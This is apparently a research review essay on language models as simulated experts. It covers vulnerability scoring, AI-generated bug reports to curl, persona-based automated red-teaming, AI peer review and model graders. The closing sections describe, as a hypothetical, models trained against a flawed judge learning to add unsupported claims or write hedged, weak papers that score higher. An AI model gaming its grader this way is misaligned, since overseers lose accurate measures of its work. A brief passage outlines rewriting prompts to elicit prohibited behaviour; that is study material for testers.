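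To test whether a model's verdict rests on the reason it gives, a researcher has to treat that reason as a prediction. Suppose a model rejects the drug study because of immortal time bias. It should then accept a version in which the groups are set on the day of diagnosis. If it rejects that version too, the study may have another flaw that justifies rejection, such as frailer patients going without the drug, so the researcher corrects that as well. A model that keeps rejecting the study and raises a new objection after each correction is probably fitting its reasons to a verdict it would have given anyway.

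## Simulated experts in security work and red-teaming

Security engineers can often check a verdict by rerunning the attack, without knowing the reasoning behind the verdict. This makes security a good field for comparing simulated experts' claims with what turns out to be true.

### What security engineers expect of a claim

When a report claims that a web server crashes on reading a very long file name, a security engineer first wants a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is and what they can already do. If only the server's administrator can choose file names, the crash hardly matters, because an administrator can already switch the server off. If any visitor can upload a file, the engineer tries to reproduce the crash, using the version number, file and commands that a good report includes. The same crash is more severe at an emergency call centre than on a hobby site.

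Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a free data-transfer program with more than 20 billion installations. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the project's seven-person security team handles a report of a suspected vulnerability. They test any code the reporter supplies and work out with the reporter exactly what triggers the flaw, what it can lead to and how severe it is. They also draft a fix, partly to check that they understand the problem. A confirmed vulnerability gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue.

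Many organisations rate the severity of security flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An assessor rates a flaw on eight metrics, such as whether an attacker needs a password and whether private data leaks, and a fixed formula turns the ratings into a score from 0 to 10. Some security engineers don't value these scores. The curl team, for example, discourages including them in its own CVE records.

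### Scoring severity

*Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models on 240 reports from Huntr, a site that pays people for finding software flaws. The models were DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, all now old. Each model played a computer security expert and rated the severity of the reported flaws. The researchers then compared its ratings with those that the software's owner and the reporter had agreed on.

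GPT-4o and the larger Llama did best, assigning the right severity level to 49.6% of reports. Answering "medium" every time would have scored 39.2%. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws. Feng and colleagues conclude that models overestimate severity far more often than they underestimate it, but at least one combination of model and prompt underestimated it in 48% of the reports.

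They trace the overestimates to three CVSS rules that the models broke:

1. **Score what the report shows, not what might follow.** In one case, an attacker could overwrite files, and the report mentioned that this might allow a break-in. The agreed rating for leaked data was "none". Every model that gave a usable rating chose "high".
2. **Scope is about authority, not damage.** The scope metric records whether an attack crosses into something that a different authority controls. The CVSS specification gives the example of a flaw in Microsoft Word that exposes all of a computer's system files, and rates its scope "unchanged". All eight models answered "changed".
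3. **Missing information is unknown, not the worst case.** Models often remarked that a report was incomplete and then raised the severity.

The second error is the clearest because the specification gives the answer, while the first is more debatable. One report described a site that let people change an account's email address without entering a password. Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, reasoned that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, and scored the flaw 6.1. The reporter had not claimed this, so Feng and colleagues treat the inference as an error. But Huntr's agreed score was 8.1 and the US National Vulnerability Database gave 3.5, so the model's score lies between two official answers. Huntr and the database disagreed on three of the four reports the researchers examined this way.

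The reports themselves also push scores upwards. Bug hunters usually earn more for severe flaws, so they have a reason to describe the worst that could happen. One plausible route to serious harm is enough for a high score, and reports rarely contain the evidence needed to rule such routes out and justify a low one. But it would be a mistake to correct every model's security judgments downwards, because in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, rated an organisation's security risks 1.66 points lower on average than human experts did.

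Models can also produce a score without applying the rule that defines it. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's written score matched the score the CVSS formula gives for the model's own ratings in only 3.4% of cases. Using a calculator to compute the score from those ratings removes the inconsistency, but it raised the average error from 1.58 to 2.08 points. This is an unusually clear case of a model matching experts' answers more closely than it follows their procedure.

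In *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2025), five families of models scored more than 31,000 catalogued vulnerabilities on eight metrics. According to Feng and colleagues, GPT-5 got about 79% of the metrics right. If its errors were independent, it would get all eight right for only about 15% of vulnerabilities (0.79⁸). The models tended to misclassify the same vulnerabilities, and combining their answers helped only slightly.

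There is less evidence about threat models. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tested whether language models could sort threats into the six categories of STRIDE, a widely used checklist that includes spoofing and tampering, but it used only six threats. Labelling a threat that someone else has described is also much easier than noticing it in the design of a new system.

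### Plausible reports and reproduced ones

Curl's maintainers have published unusually detailed records of AI-written reports. From 2019, the project paid for vulnerability reports, and more than 15% of them turned out to be real. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, and *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) explains that "AI slop" was a major reason for stopping the payments. These reports looked serious and sometimes took a long time to disprove. Stenberg blames people more than AI, according to the Linux news site LWN. He had asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting to it.

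By April 2026, nearly all reports to curl involved AI and the confirmed share was back to 15–16%, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Maintainers of Firefox, the Linux kernel, Python and many other projects told him they saw the same trend. The use of AI was no longer a sign of a bad report. The models had improved and curl had stopped paying for reports, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

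The remaining disagreements are mostly about what counts as a vulnerability. In May, Anthropic's model Mythos reported five "confirmed security vulnerabilities" in curl. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the security team spent several hours reviewing them and accepted one as a vulnerability, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described. Mythos's report also listed about twenty bugs that it didn't call vulnerabilities, and almost none of those were false alarms.

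A larger test followed in November. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that Anthropic's free scanning service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities, together with code to reproduce them. (The service uses Mythos and other Claude models, according to Gooding (2026), in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*.) The maintainers reached these verdicts:

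| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The completely wrong report proposed a fix that would have introduced the vulnerability it described. But 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing. The scanner was good at finding faults but poor at judging whether they mattered to an attacker. Stenberg calls the reports high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". Curl's maintainers had recently raised their threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities, so they might have accepted a few more of the 36 a year earlier.

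This distinction affects how accurate a scanner appears. The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic claims 94.2% of findings across all projects are true. On curl, the rate would be 91% if every real fault counts as true and 11% if only vulnerabilities do. The difference means more work for maintainers. In *The pressure* (May 2026), Stenberg describes receiving more than one report a day. For each real vulnerability, the team has to verify the claim, write a fix, find out when the flaw first appeared and explain it to the public.

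AISLE is a company whose engineers use AI tools to search for flaws. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credits it with 35 published vulnerabilities in curl in about a year, more than any other group or individual has ever found in the project. He describes its findings as detailed, accurate and "backed up by a team of skilled humans". This is strong evidence that AI systems can find real flaws in heavily tested software, but weaker evidence about how well a model can judge flaws on its own, because AISLE's specialists were also involved.

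### Giving automated testers a role

Red-teamers also test AI models. Automated methods usually start with a set of test prompts, rewrite them many times and keep the versions that draw out behaviour the developer wants to prevent. If one model does all the rewriting, its rewrites may repeat the same few ideas, so researchers have tried giving the model different roles.

*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used two kinds of role, "red-teaming expert" and "regular AI user". Its prompts succeeded up to 144.1% more often than those of RainbowPlus, an existing automated method, and were about as varied. That figure is the best of several results and is a relative increase, so a success rate of 20%, for example, would rise to about 49%. A follow-up, *PersonaTeaming* (2026), again found higher success rates with varied prompts, on both closed and open-weight models. It also let people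 write their own roles and work alongside the system, which 11 industry practitioners tried.

These results are a good reason to use roles in automated testing, but they don't show that the simulated specialists test as real ones would, because the 2025 comparison was with another program. Varied prompts can also expose the same weakness repeatedly. A count of distinct weaknesses that the developers thought worth fixing would be more informative, just as curl's count of confirmed vulnerabilities is more informative than its count of reports. The "regular user" role may be useful because ordinary people run into problems that a specialist wouldn't think to look for.

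### Estimating risk

Some questions in security have no answer that anyone can look up, such as how much damage criminals would do with a more capable AI system. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study led by the organisation SaferAI, break such questions into parts:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

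Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each part of one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, would change if attackers had AI of a given ability. They followed IDEA, a version of the Delphi method described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). In this method, each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess and a level of confidence, and the group discusses the estimates before a second round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the same questions in five expert roles, but in only one round, because a second round had made little difference in early trials.

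The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. Because these quantities are multiplied together to get total risk, an estimator who is 60% too low on each of attackers, attacks and damage will put the total at about a sixteenth of the right figure (0.4³ = 0.064). The human experts predicted a much larger rise in total risk than the simulated experts, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts also disagreed less with one another, and sometimes predicted less damage from a more capable AI than from a weaker one.

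Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The human panel was small (nine of 43 invited experts accepted), and one member apparently ignored the baseline figure and gave an estimate three times lower. But the study used simulated experts for all nine of its scenarios and compared them with a human panel on only one. A single specialist checked the other eight for implausible values. If the model's estimates were too low for ransomware, they may well have been too low elsewhere, and a reviewer looking for implausible numbers could easily miss a consistent bias.

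Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, put the same ransomware questions to panels simulated with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Both models' estimates were again close to the human experts' on probabilities and further off on counts. This time, Opus predicted larger increases than the humans did for the most capable AI, so the direction of the error seems to depend on the model or the prompt.

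One of the gaps came from the wording of a question. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay about $550,000. The question was about the amount paid, but four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from the average over all victims (0.3 × $550,000 = $165,000). With clearer wording, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median. The misreading makes an estimate 70% too low, the same as the largest gap in SaferAI's study. That may be a coincidence, but it is worth checking before concluding that simulated experts are cautious by nature.

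Lorenz and Fritz also had their panels predict how well various AI agents had scored on security benchmarks, where the real scores were known. The predictions of GPT-5.1 and Opus had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with those scores, but most of this accuracy disappeared when the researchers hid the agents' names. The predictions evidently relied on information about which AI systems are strong, which is useful but quite different from information about how many criminals will use them.

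The roles made little difference. In the first round, estimates from different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while estimates from the same role on different models differed by 4.8 points. After the simulated experts saw a summary of the group's views, these gaps shrank to 0.5 and 4.4 points. In another test, replacing the five specialists, who included a malware analyst and a compliance officer, with five identical general forecasters changed the estimates by only 2 to 3 points. Two human panels had differed by 16.6 points on the same questions.

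*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, recommends using simulated experts in a structured process like those used for human panels. That makes sense for finding badly worded questions, but the structure can't create disagreement that the simulated experts lack. When one model plays every panelist, the discussion round mostly removes the little variety that the roles added. Based on their survey of security operations staff, Giarimpampa and colleagues likewise recommended simulated respondents for testing questionnaires, but not for replacing experts.

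### When many testers find nothing

Shared habits do the most harm when a group is searching for flaws, because the group's value depends on its members finding different ones. If ten testers each independently find 30% of a program's flaws, the chance that all ten miss a given flaw is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%, so together they find about 97%.

Now suppose half the flaws are invisible to every tester, and each tester finds 60% of the rest. Each still finds 30% of all flaws, so measuring each tester alone would show no difference, but the group can never find more than half.

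| Number of testers | Independent: 1 − 0.7ⁿ | Shared blind spots: 0.5 × (1 − 0.4ⁿ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

Shared blind spots also distort a common estimate of how many flaws remain. The method, which ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, multiplies the numbers of flaws found by two testers and divides by the number they both found. If a program has 100 flaws and two independent testers find 30 each, they will have about 9 in common, and 30 × 30 / 9 gives the correct total of 100. If both testers can find only the same 50 flaws, they will have about 18 in common, and 30 × 30 / 18 gives 50. The estimate omits the flaws that neither tester could have found, so the search looks nearly complete.

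When a large team of simulated experts finds nothing, the result may be weak evidence that a program is secure, because the experts may share blind spots. Suppose there is an even chance that a program contains one serious flaw. If ten independent testers find nothing, the chance falls to about 3%. But if there is a 50% probability that none of them can see that kind of flaw, the chance falls only to 33%, and a thousand more testers of the same kind would not lower it further. Real testers probably fall somewhere between these two cases. However, simulated panels have a small effective number of experts, and models share mistakes when they score vulnerabilities. Both findings suggest that adding roles to one model is closer to the second case than to the first.

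Something similar happened with curl in August 2026. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) quotes a post in which Stenberg said that Mythos couldn't find any more problems and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Within days, AISLE's system had produced 29 reports, and the maintainers accepted six as vulnerabilities, all low severity. Fort works for AISLE and had an interest in publicising the result, but Stenberg had posted the empty results beforehand, and the curl team decided which reports were valid. Stenberg reports in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that by October the project was preparing to fix 22 vulnerabilities, including one "rather significant flaw" that made it bring the release forward.

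The empty lists were probably accurate about what those tools could still find after months of fixes. Users could measure how much a tool misses by running it on an old version of the program with known flaws that the model could not have read about in training. Those flaws should be ones that people or other kinds of tools found, because a flaw the same model found first can't be in its blind spot.

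## Language models as reviewers and graders of expert work

Security engineers can check a reported flaw by rerunning the attack, but no such test shows whether a paper deserves publication or a treatment plan is complete. Specialists have to judge these things, and people now use language models for some of that work, in peer review and grading. In peer review, researchers look for problems in a manuscript and advise on whether to publish it. In grading, a model compares an answer with criteria that specialists have written.

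A fluent reader who doesn't know the field will notice an undefined term or an unlabeled chart. Specialists also notice when a relevant comparison is missing. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) quotes a reviewer who wanted a paper to include a comparison with Car–Parrinello molecular dynamics, a simulation method common for small distortions of a molecule. Someone who had never heard of the method could not have told from the manuscript that the comparison was missing.

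Grading expert work is also difficult without expert training. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models planning the first tests for a throat cancer often proposed scans and biopsies but left out hepatitis B screening. To anyone without medical training, the plan would look like a sensible list of tests.

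### Feedback on human reviews

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest randomised test of AI in peer review, run at ICLR, a major AI conference. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet sent reviewers comments on their reviews but did not review any papers itself. The researchers randomly chose papers to have none, half or all of their reviews receive comments. The system looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and rude remarks. It did not suggest new criticisms, and reviewers could ignore its comments.

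Of the 18,946 reviews that received comments, reviewers revised 26.6%, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two AI researchers then read the old and new versions of 100 revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the new version 89% of the time. All 100 came from reviewers who had adopted most of their suggestions, so the result shows that the suggestions helped when reviewers followed them. Revised reviews were also about 80 words longer, and Thakkar and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judging reviews were biased towards long ones.

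The acceptance rate for papers was 32.3% in the feedback group and 30.8% in the control group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This is unsurprising, because the system mostly helped reviewers express criticisms they already had. It seldom flagged a reviewer's misunderstanding of the paper, since it had to quote a passage proving the mistake. In one case where it did, a reviewer had asked how a method performed on the Llama model, and the system cited a table with the answer. The reviewer then asked about a newer version of Llama instead.

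### An AI review for every paper

AAAI, another large AI conference, went further for its 2026 meeting by giving each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which ran on a frontier model with credits donated by OpenAI and cost less than $1 per paper. It examined each paper in five stages, ran code to check the mathematics, searched the literature, and then revised its own draft, but it gave no scores.

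Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, about a third of them on AI reviews and the rest on human ones. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points they had not considered. But they also rated AI reviews as more likely to dwell on minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to contain technical errors (by 0.22). Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI reviews were poor at assessing novelty and importance.

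The survey was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews came from the AI system. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. This may be because only the human reviews came with scores that could get a paper rejected.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on planted errors. A language model made 783 altered versions of published papers, each with one new flaw, and a model judge decided whether the system's review had identified the flaw.

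| Where the planted error was | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Evaluation of the method | 52% | 75% |
| Story (how the paper frames its problem) | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |

The system found errors of correctness more often than errors of presentation, which is evidence that model reviewers respond to more than surface polish. But the test did not include flawed papers with excellent prose, the case that worries people most. GPT-4o's generous marks for law in the Polish legal examination are a reason to take this worry seriously.

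Significance was the hardest category of error. The stage devoted to it caught 53% of those errors, but only 45% appeared in the final review, so the system found some important problems and then left them out of its report. No human reviewers took the test, and the detection rates don't account for false alarms, so a system that flagged everything as an error would have scored well.

### Whether the criticisms are any good

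Kim and colleagues counted bad criticisms as well as good ones. They recruited 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, nearly all from Nature Communications. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and others from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could also read the supplementary files and run code. The scientists judged in turn whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence from the reviewer. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

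| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Full marks on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The models made more false criticisms than the best human reviewers, but their correct ones mattered more on average. This higher average is probably due in part to the limit of five points per model. Human reviewers made about nine points on average and often included small corrections. Anyone who reports only their five best points will have a higher average than someone who reports everything, although Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a stricter bar for AI. The scientists gave full marks 544 times to points from the best human reviewers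 and 259 times to points from GPT-5.2, so an author would have received about twice as many fully useful criticisms from the best human.

According to the scientists' free comments, most of the models' false criticisms arose because the models didn't know a subfield's methodological conventions, lost track of material spread over a long paper and its supplements, or exaggerated minor issues. The first problem is a failure to apply an evidentiary norm. For example, a model may object to a missing control experiment when everyone in the subfield accepts a different safeguard.

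Specialists also disagree with one another most about significance. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time but chose the same level of significance only 60% of the time.

AI reviewers can add to human reviews, but three of them would be a poor replacement for three people. A single AI reviewer made 27% of the criticisms in a given human's review, and another human made 26%. Three AI reviewers together commented on 83% of the parts of the paper that a human had criticised, but made only 46% of that person's criticisms. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points matched nothing in any human review, and 82% of those were correct.

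The models also repeated one another's criticisms. If we pair every point in one review with every point in another, the two points match in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers and 3% of pairs from two humans. Some of this difference is arithmetic, because shorter reviews produce fewer pairs. Two reviewers who make nine points each and share two have 2 matches among 81 pairs, or 2.5%, while two who make four points each and share one have 1 match among 16, or 6%. Short reviews could double the rate, but they can't explain a sevenfold difference.

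Length distorts comparisons in the other direction when models can write as much as they like. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), a GPT model made a median of 36 points per review, against 11 for humans. It covered 52% of the concerns that human reviewers had raised about ICLR papers, compared with 27% for another human. Most of that lead disappeared after the researchers controlled for length. Coverage was lower for papers in Nature Communications, at 33% for the model and 14% for a human. The models also tended to request further experiments, while people more often asked for clarification or rewording. An extra experiment can take months, so requesting one without good reason harms the authors.

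### Scores and final decisions

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compares reviewers' scores with the final decisions at ICLR 2026, where some of the reviews were apparently written by AI. Across the 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind, human scores ranked a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for AI scores. For papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were 80% and 75%, so some of the original difference came from having few AI scores per paper to average.

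People saw these scores when they made the final decisions, so the comparison measures agreement with the committee rather than skill at recognising good research. Committees are also an unreliable standard. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, another AI conference, had two committees review the same sample of papers. According to Kim and colleagues, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted each time.

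### Telling a fatal flaw from a small one

A more demanding approach is to have a model's work graded by people who have spent months on the same question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had one author of each paper grade the results. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. They did all the engineering, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

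These graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach, but their objections were specific. One agent tested a few signals inside a model, found that none worked, and then made what the grader called "a huge leap" to the conclusion that no useful signal existed.

The agents also consulted AI reviewers over many rounds of revision. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the flaws that the original authors found. For example, both objected that an agent had hand-picked the personality traits it studied. But the AI reviews listed these flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have redesigned the study. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

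It is unclear how good these AI reviewers were, because a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected both papers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that recommendation too much weight.

The scientists in Kim's study, however, rated the models' criticisms as more significant than the humans'. The difference may come from the limit of five points, which forced the models to choose. If so, asking for a short review could fix part of the problem. But the two studies used different models and very different papers, so this needs a direct test.

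### Grading against experts' criteria

Studies of grading usually compare a model judge's verdicts with those of specialists. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs in Expert Knowledge Tasks* (Szymanski et al., 2024), an early study, had both choose the better of two answers. The judge agreed with the specialists 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health. If guessing would produce 50% agreement, these rates correspond to kappas of only 0.36 and 0.28.

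Zhang and colleagues report much higher agreement in cancer care. They wrote 17,688 criteria for decisions about 405 patients, each tied to one patient's records at one point in time. Three clinical experts and a model judge applied the criteria to 108 answers.

| What the criteria covered | Judge and experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical decisions | 76.3% | 77.6% |
| Use of the available evidence | 77.7% | 77.9% |
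| The patient's current state, and whether the evidence is sufficient | 69.0% | 69.3% |
| Unsupported claims and safety rules | about 89% | about 97% |
| All criteria | 80.1% | 84.0% |

The 97% follows from the other figures if the 108 answers had the same mix of criteria as the full set. Zhang and colleagues highlight the third row, where the grader has to decide whether the evidence is sufficient and agreement was lowest. But the experts found those criteria equally hard. The judge fell behind on unsupported claims and safety rules, where it disagreed with the experts roughly four times as often as they disagreed among themselves. This weakness is more worrying because those cases were clear to the experts, who almost always agreed on them.

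*MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether models can use new results from cancer trials, with GPT-4o grading the longer answers from 1 to 5. Two clinicians also graded 100 of those answers. On the two kinds of task, GPT-4o's grades differed from the clinicians' consensus by an average of 0.31 and 0.43 points when the clinicians agreed with each other, and by 1.82 and 1.32 points when they disagreed.

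Arithmetic also partly explains this finding. Suppose one clinician gives an answer 1, the other gives it 5, and their average counts as the consensus. A judge that fully agrees with either clinician will be 2 points off. The larger errors therefore show that a single score hides real disagreement on hard cases, but they don't show that GPT-4o became less reliable on them.

The correlations are easier to interpret. GPT-4o's grades had correlations of 0.83 and 0.64 with the clinicians' consensus. If the clinicians' grades have a correlation of r with each other, a third clinician just like them should have a correlation with their average of:

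r / √((1 + r) / 2)

The clinicians' own correlations were 0.76 and 0.62, so the formula gives 0.81 and 0.69. GPT-4o did about as well as a third clinician on the first kind of task and slightly worse on the second.

### Why a detailed rubric helps

A rubric is a list of criteria with instructions for scoring them. When oncologists write "recommends hepatitis B screening before treatment" as a criterion, they have already decided that the test matters for this patient. The judge only has to check whether the answer recommends the test, which is mostly a reading task. Without the criterion, the judge would have to notice by itself that the recommendation was missing.

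In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) offer scales for qualities such as accuracy and completeness that could apply to any patient. They acknowledge that graders still need criteria for each case to establish which findings and omissions matter. A judge instructed only to "check for completeness" has to decide that without guidance.

Specialists' decisions improved the answers in the cancer study in the same way. When Zhang and colleagues replaced a focused request with a broad one, the quality of decisions fell in all 30 models, by a median of 10.5 points out of 100. A checklist-like request raised it in 28 of them. Evidently the models could supply some of the missing steps but failed to identify when they were needed. The checklist also made unsupported claims more likely in 28 of the models, perhaps because it led them to fill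 in every item.

Examples can convey grading standards that a rubric's wording doesn't. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) had four models grade 122 short patient summaries by medical students. Two experts had already agreed on scores for six criteria. Some prompts contained only the rubric and the case, while others added three graded summaries and the reasons for their grades.

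| Model | Exact match with experts, rubric only | With examples and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 76% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 67% |
| Mistral 7B | 48% | 60% |

For Mistral Large, examples without reasons lowered agreement, and adding the reasons more than reversed the loss. Telling the models to think step by step barely helped when there were no examples, but the prompts also told them to output only scores, so they couldn't write out their thinking. Agreement was generally highest on yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the summary identified the patient, and lower on whether the student had turned raw facts into medical concepts.

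Claude gave almost identical scores each time it graded the same summary. This was true even when it had only the rubric and matched the experts just 59% of the time, so consistent scores are not evidence that a grader is applying the experts' standard.

The study's main result for Mistral Large is a Gwet's coefficient of 0.85, which isn't comparable with a kappa. Kim's scientists agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, which gave a kappa of 0.28 but a Gwet's coefficient of 0.82. The two differ because most of the criticisms were correct, which puts the agreement expected by chance at about 80% under kappa but only about 20% under Gwet's method. Risk-of-bias studies that report kappa may therefore look much worse than grading studies with similar raw agreement.

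The judge will also repeat any mistakes in the rubric. If the rubric calls for a test that a patient has a good reason to skip, a judge that follows the rubric will mark down the better answer.

### How experts probe an answer

Specialists test a system's understanding with probing questions as well as by checking criteria. Martin-Boyle and colleagues watched ten scientists question a system built on Mixtral-8x7B, a small and now old model, about their own papers. Some combined an easy part and a hard part in one question to see where the system would fail. One scientist asked misleading questions to see whether it would accept a false premise.

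The scientists then compared the answers with their papers, paying close attention to numbers, tables and equations. They also noticed true statements that didn't answer the question. When one scientist asked how manufacturers make diffractive optics, which are components that bend light with fine surface patterns, the system described the optics' properties and uses. A grader looking only for false statements would have found little wrong with that answer. Several scientists gave the system credit for admitting that it couldn't read a figure or didn't have enough information. Some changed their minds about an answer after deciding their own question had been ambiguous.

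The scientists' approach resembles an oral examination, in which each question depends on the last answer. A judge with a fixed rubric sees one answer and can't follow up. But only one of the ten scientists set out to check whether the references were real before the researchers gave them a list of possible errors. Working through the list's 34 questions also tired them out.

### When models grade models

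Developers can train a model with a judge's grades and then use a similar judge to measure the improvement. Suppose the judge counts correct points but misses unsupported claims, while specialists subtract a point for each unsupported claim. One answer makes eight correct points and no unsupported claims, and another makes nine correct points and two unsupported claims. The judge would score them 8 and 9, while specialists would score them 8 and 7.

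Training on the judge's grades makes answers like the second more common. The judge's score then rises from 8 to 9 while the specialists' score falls from 8 to 7. Any number of other judges with the same weakness will also report an improvement, much as a search for software flaws can look complete when the searchers share blind spots. Only grades from outside the training loop, such as the specialists' own, would reveal the decline.

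Thede and colleagues found no evidence that GPT-4o favoured longer answers or answers from its own family of models, and seven different judges broadly agreed on which methods worked best. This is good evidence against two simple biases. It doesn't address the risk of training models on a judge's grades, because their models learned from trial results instead.

A milder form of circularity is already common in research on AI review. In the AAAI test, one language model generated the errors and another judged whether the AI review had caught them. Errors that are easy for a model to generate may also be easy for a model to find. Thakkar and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet both to write suggestions and to estimate how many the reviewers had adopted, though they checked the estimate separately.

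Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI judge of research could drive rapid progress, since developers could train agents against it. This makes the judge's accuracy more important, because an agent trained against a reviewer that accepts weak but well-hedged papers would learn to write them.

### Do people correct AI reviews or defer to them?

Conferences that use AI reviews rely on people to catch the AI's mistakes. The available figures suggest that most people don't simply defer to it. At AAAI, 13.8% of committee members said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, and 55.6% said it hadn't. At ICLR 2025, reviewers adopted about 18% of the AI suggestions they received.

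However, a committee member who reports no change of view after an AI review may have ignored the review or never read it, rather than corrected it. A change of view isn't necessarily deference either, since a good reviewer should reconsider when an AI review identifies a real error. People may also misjudge what influenced them.

Some reviewers show signs of deferring to language models. One ICLR reviewer complained that a paper covered too few visual tasks. The feedback system suggested two questions for the authors, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. At ICLR 2026, authors alleged that 58 reviews were AI-generated, and the detection program Pangram classified 86% of those as fully AI-written. The people who submitted them may have read the papers and agreed with every word, but a review written entirely by a model shows no sign that anyone corrected it.

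An experiment could separate the possibilities. With the participants' consent, organisers could add a description of a real flaw to the AI reviews of some randomly chosen papers and a description of an invented flaw to others. Reviewers who check the AI's work would lower their scores only for the real flaw, those who defer to it would lower them for both, and those who ignore it would lower them for neither. There is reason to expect some deference, since nearly all of Martin-Boyle's scientists left the references unchecked even though the answers were about their own papers. Conference reviewers know the papers less well and usually have several to review.

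## Making simulated experts closer to real ones, and checking the result

Researchers have tried to improve simulated experts by giving the model some of what real experts know: written rules, current documents, experts' past answers, long interviews and worked reasoning. The material gets harder to collect roughly in that order, and each kind improves a different aspect of the simulation.

### Rules and current documents

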